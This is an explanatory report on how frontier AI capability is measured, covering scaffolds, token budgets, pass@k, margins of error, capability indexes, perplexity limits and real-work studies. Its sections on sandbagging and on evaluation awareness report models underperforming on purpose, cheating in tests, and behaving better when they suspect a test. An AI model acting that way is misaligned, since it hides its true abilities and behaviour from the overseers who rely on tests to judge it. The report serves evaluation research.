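*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) shows how several of these causes can combine. The study ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, the test of research with tools, with three attempts per question. One scaffold was a simple loop of thinking and acting, another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress, and the third had the model write a complete plan before it started. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 14 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst. But a software defect had crashed many runs, mostly in the two more elaborate scaffolds, and the crashes counted as wrong answers. Excluding the affected runs widened the gap to 28 points.

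The simple loop also had different tools, so the way the scaffolds organize the work doesn't explain all of the 28 points. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money, so even the best scaffold may not show the most these models can do. Starace expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold. GPT-5.5 depended on it very little, with a gap of six points, but among the three Claude models, the strongest gained the most on the harder questions. Testers therefore can't count on elicitation becoming less important as models improve.

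### Tuning the scaffold before the main run

METR uses its small set of development tasks to find and remove obstacles that keep an agent from showing what it can do. For example, METR can adjust the scaffold if an agent writes commands in a form that the scaffold can't read, but it still counts the failure if the agent misunderstands the problem.

If METR adjusted the scaffold on the main tasks instead, the scaffold could end up suiting only those tasks. Choosing the scaffold with the best test score out of many would also partly reward luck, as does choosing the best of 20 versions of a model. After the main run, METR checks whether the agent had enough tokens. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the software that runs the tests breaks and some tasks need repair, though the roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day.

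This routine makes a low score less likely to come from a bad setup, but it can't rule out a better one. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in the original time-horizon study and less on the others, and it regards the resulting horizons as reasonable lower bounds. Uneven effort can also distort a trend. If newer models get more tuning than older ones, some of the measured progress comes from the tuning.

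### Larger budgets and more answers

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores rise when models get more tokens and more chances to answer. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. Their main experiment tested three versions of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model made ten runs per task, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. When a run became too long for the model to read at once, the model wrote a summary that replaced the earlier parts.

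The model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. In half of the runs, the model learned after each submission whether that answer was right. The table shows the average gains in percentage points. These gains overlap, so adding them would count some of the improvement twice.

| Benchmark | Larger token budget than usual | Repeated answers instead of only the first | Ten short runs instead of one long run, same total tokens |
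|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +11.7 | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +11.9 | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | +0.3 | +14.2 | +28.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | +0.3 | +14.4 | +2.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +1.3 | +10.4 | +6.3 |

The gains in the first column, which are large for mathematics and very small for programming, can't be compared directly because the token budgets grew by different amounts. The budget for FrontierMath grew tenfold, from one million to ten million tokens, while the budget for Terminal-Bench grew by only about a third, from 7.3 million to ten million. If Terminal-Bench scores kept rising at the same pace, a tenfold increase would add about nine points, and all six models were still improving on it when they reached the limit. On SWE-bench Pro, where the budget nearly doubled, the same calculation gives only about one point.

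On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at fairly small budgets, while the later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate how much better new models are than old ones. However, the FrontierMath result comes from just 12 problems, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised the score by 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and by nine when it didn't. A programmer can often provide that feedback by running tests, but someone asking an exam-style question because nobody knows the answer can't. Even without feedback, the scoring was generous because it gave credit if any of the model's several answers was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.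 The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

Budgets can also change which model seems best. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of summarizing medical evidence, at first stopped agents after 40 messages. It then raised the limit to 80 for the three agents that had reached 40 most often, on the 24 items where at least one agent had done so. The paper concludes that the original ranking depends on the budget and does not present it as a property of the models.

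More tokens don't improve every weak result, however. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tests whether agents can turn their abilities into something cheap to use on a large scale. It repeated 21 runs that had ended when the agent used up its five million tokens, this time without the cutoff. Some agents did much better, but many weak results had other causes. The agents knew their budget, so keeping to it was arguably part of the task. An employer paying for the tokens would agree, but a regulator asking what a well-funded criminal group could do with the model would care more about the runs without a cutoff.

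### One success in several attempts

Researchers use pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of possible selections that contain no success. With two successes in ten attempts, C(8, 5) is 56 and C(10, 5) is 252, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Testers then average the result over all tasks.

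Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@10 scores. If one model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any attempt, its pass@10 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the other always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@10 is still 20%. METR's results are closer to the second pattern, since for most pairings of a model and a task, the model either succeeded every time or failed every time.

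Pass@k is the right measure when failed attempts matter little and something can pick out the successful one. A mathematician can run a model a hundred times and use a proof checker to find a correct proof. Similarly, an attacker needs only one working way into a system. But if an agent cancels an airline customer's booking by mistake, it doesn't help the customer that nine other attempts would have gone well. Pass@k is also useless if guessing works, because ten random guesses at a four-option question have a 94% chance of including the right answer. McFadyen and colleagues left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and they required success in at least two runs when they compared which tasks each model could do.

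Ten attempts normally use ten times as many tokens as one, so comparing pass@10 with pass@1 mixes the effect of more attempts with the effect of more tokens. To separate the two, the last column of the table gives results for ten short runs that share the token total of one long run. Short runs helped most on the exam and the medical conversations, which don't need long work with tools. On FrontierMath, the average gain was small, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

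### Refusing and failing on purpose

A model may also fail a task it could do because it refuses or deliberately underperforms. Testers can see open refusals in the model's answers and count them separately from mistakes. They can also ask the developer for a version with the safeguards turned off. Deliberate underperformance on a test, called sandbagging, is much harder to detect because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an unintended one.

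A model can score below its ability for different reasons, which need different remedies. More tokens help an agent that ran out of them, and a calculator helps one that makes arithmetic errors, but neither would help with a model that could give the right answer and gives another. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers, may recover some of this hidden ability, but it may also teach the model something new. In that case, a higher score doesn't show what the model could do before.

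Models can underperform on purpose, or "sandbag", when a prompt tells them to or gives them a reason to, but this is only weak evidence of how often they do so on real capability tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two checks for sandbagging in GPT-5. METR had an AI system read the model's written reasoning. This review indicated that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI then answered a checklist about whether anything could have made the results misleading, and its answers further increased METR's confidence.

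Reading a model's written reasoning is a fairly strong check on anything that takes planning. In a related experiment, METR gave models clues to problems they could not otherwise solve. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect this from the text. The check is weaker if a model can underperform without writing down a plan. The checklist depends on the developer's knowledge and candour. A score far below what would be expected from the model's results on similar tests is another warning sign, but a broken task could equally be the cause. Some doubt remains after all these checks, and developers can allow for it with a safety margin in their risk policies.

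### Models that suspect a test

A model that sandbags only on tests has to be able to tell tests from ordinary work. Otherwise it would do equally badly for its users, who would probably notice. Evaluation awareness, the recognition that one is probably taking a test, has become common. In a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research presented in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost nothing to near the US level within months.

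A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that possibility. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, in which investigators examine a model's internal states for signs that awareness influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators found such signs in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. It also points out that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe.

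Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models acted in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and a correct explanation had the opposite effect to a wrong one. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. A model may therefore fail a safety test because it thinks the test is measuring something else, even if it would behave safely in ordinary work.

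*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a newer model that found a large effect in the more worrying direction. In an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The line reveals the test's purpose as well as its existence, so the result is compatible with what Hsu and Arnesen found. peralice calls the work tentative, and the experiment used only one, rather artificial environment.

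Evaluation awareness threatens tests of behaviour more directly than it threatens tests of capability. Recognizing a mathematics test doesn't help a model solve the problems. But a model usually knows that it shouldn't delete a colleague's files, so if it recognizes a test of whether it would, it can pass by leaving them alone this once. The result is then weak evidence of what it would do with files it believed to be real. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that awareness has already influenced the results of tests of behaviour.

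A capability score can also understate what a model can do if the model underperforms deliberately. It might do so on a test of dangerous abilities if it predicts that a high score would lead to restrictions or retraining. Even without such a motive, a model might put less effort into a scenario it treats as fiction. Recognizing that it is being tested can also raise a model's score, if it then looks for what the grader checks instead of doing the task.

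One response is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes having a new model respond to users' past conversations, with identifying details removed. Tests of rare and dangerous abilities are harder to disguise this way, since few ordinary conversations call for those abilities.

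## Statistical error, consistency and combined scores

A model's score depends partly on which questions are on the test, even if testers bring out the best the model can do. GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions, and a model would probably score a few points higher or lower on a different set of 198 equally hard ones.

### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a model can answer a share p of all questions of a certain kind. Each result is 1 or 0, so it lies 1 − p away from the average with probability p, and p away with probability 1 − p. The average squared distance, called the variance, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root:

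SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For a score of 90% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/198), or 2.1 percentage points. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so the margin is roughly four points either way. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions. A score of 55.5% on the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam has a margin of about two points, while 64.8% on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 has one of nearly 12.

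The formula fails for extreme scores. A model that answered all 198 questions correctly would have a margin of error of zero, as if it could never miss such a question. The Wilson interval handles these cases better and gives a range from 98.1% to 100%.

Related questions also widen the margin of error. If a test consists of families of m similar questions, and results within a family have a correlation of r, the variance of the average score is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With families of four and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6 and the margin is about a quarter wider. If results within each family were always identical, 200 questions in 50 families would give only as much precision as 50 independent questions.

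Five runs of GPQA Diamond produce 990 answers but cover only 198 questions, so putting 990 into the formula wrongly shrinks the margin from 4.2 points to 1.9. Repetition averages out random variation in a model's answers to each question, but it doesn't reduce the error that comes from which questions the test happens to contain. If the model gave the same answers on every run, the margin would stay at 4.2 points. For someone who cares only about these 198 questions, however, variation between runs is the only random error. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard's margins of about 2.5 points presumably describe only variation between runs, because they are far too narrow to allow for a different choice of tasks.

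Two models that took the same test should be compared question by question. Suppose model A answers 178 of the 198 questions correctly and model B answers 172. If they had taken separate tests of this size, the margin of error on their three-point gap would be about six points, so the gap would be weak evidence that A is better. On the same test, only the questions that exactly one model got right help show which is better. If A solved six questions that B missed, and B solved none that A missed, two equally good models would produce such a one-sided split only 3% of the time. If instead A solved 20 that B missed, and B solved 14 that A missed, a split at least that uneven would occur 39% of the time by chance. Both cases give the same totals, so readers can't distinguish them on a leaderboard that lists only totals.

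None of these margins accounts for a change of grader or test software. Caban cites an experiment in which swapping the language model that played the customer changed agents' success rates by up to nine points. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 of which did not report how much graders agreed beyond chance. Caban chose the papers to cover known problems, so the proportion may not be typical.

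### Right on average and right every time

An average score also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose an agent reads 97% of invoices correctly. If every invoice has an independent 3% chance of being misread on each try, the agent will read a given invoice correctly five times in a row 0.97⁵, or 86%, of the time. If it always misreads the same 3% of invoices and never misreads the others, it will read 97% of them correctly all five times.

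An agent that gets 3% of invoices wrong may be making independent errors on each run or failing on the same invoices every time. Either way, a single pass gets 30 of every 1,000 invoices wrong. Running the agent three times and taking the majority answer would cut independent errors from 3% to about 0.3%. It wouldn't help with the invoices that always fail, though staff might learn to recognize those and read them themselves.

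The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If a model makes n attempts and c of them succeed,

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k).

With five successes in six attempts, pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. The more familiar pass@4, which requires only one success in four attempts, is 100% for the same results.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this to questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google team kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote variants with different names, wording or layout. Four people tried each original question, and at least three had to get it right. An audit removed 115 of the 251 remaining question families, mostly because of ambiguities,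 errors in the answer key or variants that changed the task, leaving 136 families of four questions each, or 544 questions in total.

Each of 18 models answered every question six times. To pass a family, a model had to get all 16 answers right in four tries at each of the four questions.

| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on four tries at the same question | Correct on all 16 tries in a family |
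|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models average 86% on the strictest measure. This matches the figure for five independent tries at 97% only by coincidence. Sixteen independent tries at 97% would have given about 60%, so the models' errors are far from independent. Repeating the same question lowers these models' scores only a little, so they mostly get a question right every time or wrong every time. Most of the drop comes from the variants. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others, and in one family 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant while rarely missing the other three. A missing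 skill doesn't easily explain such failures, since the other three questions need the same skill.

Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points, made up 73% of wrong answers, as classified by a language model. More reasoning did little to reduce these errors. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only three on visual ones.

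The team chose questions that models had gotten wrong, so the 86% doesn't estimate how reliable models are on easy questions in general. It also doesn't show that people are more reliable, because people got 90.8% of the final original questions right on one try, less than the best models, and nobody had to answer 16 times. Consistency scores are also more sensitive to faults in a test than single-try scores. If five of the 544 questions, each in a different family, had a wrong stored answer, a perfect model would lose about one point on single tries but nearly four on whole families. Refusals have a similar effect. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on only 1.6% of tries, but this lowered its score in the last column by 4.4 points.

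### Estimating ability and difficulty together

A percentage depends on how hard the questions are, so 60% on one test may be a better result than 90% on another. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the models' abilities and the items' difficulties from the same results. It gives a model of ability θ a probability σ(a(θ − b)) of solving an item of difficulty b, where σ is an S-shaped curve and a, called the item's discrimination, sets its steepness. A program starts with guesses for θ, a and b, calculates how probable they make the models' actual right and wrong answers, and adjusts them until that probability is as high as possible. An item that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty estimate, and a model that solves such items gets a high ability estimate.

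The predictions depend only on the difference θ − b, so adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change them. The zero point is therefore a convention, as is the size of the units.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index treats each whole benchmark as one item. Its formula is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its discrimination. This lets the index compare models that have taken different tests. Suppose model X scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one, and that α is 1 for both. A score of 50% means that X's capability equals the easy benchmark's difficulty. A score of 12% puts X two units below the hard benchmark, because σ(−2) is about 0.12. The hard benchmark is therefore two units harder. Model Y has taken only the hard one and scored 88%, which puts it two units above that benchmark and four above X.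 The formula predicts that Y would score 98% on the easy benchmark, which it never took.

The results in this example all depend on X's scores. If a bad scaffold held X to 12% on the hard benchmark when it could have scored 27%, the two benchmarks are only one unit apart and Y is three units ahead of X instead of four. The real index has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, so no single result matters this much, but most models have results on fewer than half of the benchmarks. Unlike Kearns's model, the index also gives each AI model a single ability, so it can't show that one is strong at coding and weak at vision. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. These scores use a later scale, on which GPT-5 has 150 instead of its original 2.7.

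Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on tests it selects. The ranking can depend on the weights. If model A scores 90% on coding and 60% on science, and model B scores 70% and 76%, A leads by 75 to 73 with equal weights. If science counts twice as much as coding, B leads by 74 to 70.

An average is easy to check, and adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the old ones, as it can when Epoch AI refits its index. But an average requires running every model on every test, and a saturated test no longer helps distinguish the best models. Artificial Analysis therefore has to replace tests, and its index had reached version 5 by October 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, thinks that developers know well enough how to raise scores, and that choosing what to measure is harder.

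### A scale without equal steps

People use indexes to measure progress as well as to rank models. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before, and dates the change to April 2024. It also uses the index to estimate how much of AI's progress came from more computing power and how much from better software. These claims hold only if a ten-point gain is the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale.

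Gregory Lewis's objection of August 2026, that no measure of AI capability is known to have equal units, therefore applies to indexes as well as time horizons. A student who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, even if the test is rather poor, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better. A score that is only loosely related to an ability can support a ranking but can't show the size of the differences.

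In the Epoch index, the S-shaped curve determines how much a gain in benchmark score counts. A rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as a rise from 88% to 95%, if the benchmark's discrimination is 1. Other curves could fit the data about as well. Lewis considers this a fairly small problem, because another curve would not change the broad picture, and is more worried that people write new tests to separate the models of the day. If newer tests have higher discrimination, steady progress can look like acceleration, and the index can correct for this only by assuming that every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape.

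Lewis applies this to the speed-up of 2024. Benchmarks released since then have about one and a half times the discrimination of earlier ones, and many test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where the new reasoning models were strong. Epoch AI points out that METR's time horizons also began growing faster in 2024. But METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the trend bends roughly where models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones, so both measures may be distorted in the same way. Lewis admits that the evidence is far from conclusive, and a real acceleration would look much the same.

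Treating time horizons as amounts of capability also gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes, so by this measure one update added more capability than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

A forecaster can accept nearly all of this and still use the charts. Stretching a scale changes the shape of a trend, but not the date on which a model passes a given point. Forecasting that date requires a scale on which past progress has been regular, and whether it has been regular is an empirical question. Comparing two rates of progress is also fairly safe if both cover the same part of the scale, since any distortion affects them about equally. The claim that progress almost doubled in speed in 2024 is still open to doubt, because the slower and faster periods lie on different parts of the scale.

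Lewis advises asking narrower questions in units that people already understand. Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad summary of AI as a whole, though they depend on much besides what the models can do.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and requires no benchmark questions (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity can be measured straight after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text.

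To measure perplexity, a tester shows the model text that it hasn't seen and records the probability pᵢ that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is four. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Log-perplexity is also called pretraining loss.

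overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

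Perplexity requires no answer key, grader or scaffold, and a model can't reach 100%. It has also shown a change in the pace of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The measurements cover 13 models and use a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the trend is an artefact of the measurement.

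OpenAI wants to use the measure to set limits as well as to track progress. Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits, defined by perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they have become better at understanding and monitoring their models.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but finds three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that it misses everything a model later learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind this objection, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

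| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, the more capable model. This argument depends only on the order of the scores, so it holds even if Lewis is right about the size of the steps.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a developer could change the training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looks worse but the model stays just as capable. In an extreme case, a model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to every word containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be highly capable. The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers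 towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, while the best downloadable models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, with a plausible range from about a third to three quarters of the current speed. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over exactly, because companies under a cap would put more effort into everything else. Lewis's objection affects the ratio of the two rates less than either rate alone, since both cover much the same part of the scale. The results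 changed little whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which weakens the suspicion that OpenAI's use of code distorts its trend.

Kaplan would add three measures to loss: a capability index for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki also wanted "other measurements", so the two disagree mainly about how much to rely on perplexity. Each company currently measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two published curves but not their heights. Before setting a shared limit, the companies would have to agree on a common sample of text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

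## Whether test scores predict performance in real work

A firm that reads a benchmark score usually wants to know how well the model would do the firm's own work. Inferring this from the score requires premise 6, that performance carries over outside the test. That premise can be false even if the questions are sound, no answers have leaked and the margin of error is small. Researchers check it by bringing parts of real work into the test. The smallest such change keeps a benchmark's tasks but replaces the automatic grader with the people who would have to approve a programmer's work.

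### Would the maintainers accept it?

A software project's maintainers decide which changes become part of the program. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark, and had them review 296 changes written by AI agents. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models released in 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, where such projects usually review code, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change.

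The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so an acceptance rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's on average. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

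The 68% figure is based on only 47 human-written changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's confidence intervals don't include. If the true rate were 55%, maintainers would still turn down about a third of passing changes, instead of half.

Some of the rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere in the program or failed to fix the reported problem. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, because many of the additional passing changes had poor code quality.

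METR does not conclude that the agents were unable to write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally revises a change after the maintainers comment on it, and METR thinks better prompts could solve many of the problems. On the other hand, the maintainers ignored the agents' failure to write tests for their own changes, which real projects often require. In the study, acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so there is little evidence that the gap was growing.

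### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, changes the tasks as well as the grader. Its 240 projects come from the freelance market and span 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis, game development and video animation. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, an average of more than 25 hours each. The Decoder puts their combined value at $144,000, an average of $600 each, and reports that they came from 358 verified freelancers.

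An agent does the whole project, and human evaluators compare its work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The table combines scores from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* with those Anthropic published in November 2026 when it introduced Claude Fable 5.2.

| Agent | Results published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
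|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | About 21% each | About 50 each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The increase came partly from better models and partly from the stronger scaffolds that the Center for AI Safety gave the mid-2026 models. The rise from six projects to 99 is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the latest score is about six points either way.

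The index gives no partial credit, which helps explain the low early scores and the fast growth. Suppose every project had 20 requirements, and an agent's chance of meeting each one was independent of the others. An agent with an 83% chance of meeting each requirement would complete about 2% of the projects, and one with a 96% chance would complete about 44%. The second agent's work would be moderately better, but a client would find it ready to use far more often.

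High scores on reasoning tests did not guarantee high scores on the freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier and in TheoPhysEval, but it matched the professionals on only about one project in five. Tests that judge work more as a client would may be better predictors. On Senior SWE-Bench, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Fable 5 under basic grading but lost once design and taste counted, and Fable 5 also did far better on the freelance projects. But this compares only two models, and most of the projects don't involve software.

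GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, also uses professionals' work as its standard. Models produce work such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and experts in the occupation compare it with a professional's version without knowing which is which. When GDPval launched, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. A month later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of its freelance projects to an acceptable standard.

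This difference probably comes from the kind of work in each test. GDPval's assignments are shorter and mostly call for documents, while a freelance project may require an animated video or a working game. Automatic grading can't explain the difference, because people judge the results in both tests. GDPval measures how often a model loses to a professional, but not how serious the consequences of a loss would be. A brief slightly less clear than the lawyer's counts the same as one that cites a nonexistent case. METR suspects that its findings about maintainers also apply to GDPval-AA, a version of the test in which a language model replaces the expert judges.

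### Whether people work faster with AI

Most people who use AI at work check its output, correct it and do part of the job themselves. They could therefore save time with an agent that fails half of its tasks, or lose time with one that passes most tests but makes mistakes that are hard to find. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers did some of their tasks with AI and some without. The developers took 19% longer with AI, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, an online summary of METR's work, but they believed it had made them faster.

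The result surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could fix 40% to 52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The later maintainer study makes the result a little less surprising, since a developer would have had to rework many of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest. In its February 2026 update, METR reported that newer models probably sped developers up considerably, but that its method could no longer measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to help and did not want to risk having to work without it. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, saving 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI would speed up, the measured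 saving is only 14%.

Developers had also started to run several agents at once. If three two-hour tasks run during the same two hours, timing them separately gives a total of six hours of work.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a different design. Everyone works on the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster, with a randomly assigned AI model, so participants can't withhold tasks. METR counts only active working time, up to eight hours. People with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

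On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 completed nearly four times as many projects as Opus 4.6, which had scored 4.2%. The two ratios can differ because a person can make up for much of what a weaker agent gets wrong. The pilot covers one task, making a script faster, which is unusually easy to measure. It also compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how fast people would have worked without AI.

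### Research without an answer key

An agent's ability to make code run faster is easier to test than its ability to choose what to study or notice that a result is worthless. METR (2026) warns that benchmarks of AI research often don't resemble the work at leading developers. An agent might find good solutions to textbook problems without being able to improve methods that specialists have optimized for years. Most of these benchmarks also have no human baseline, or one that covers only eight or 40 hours of work.

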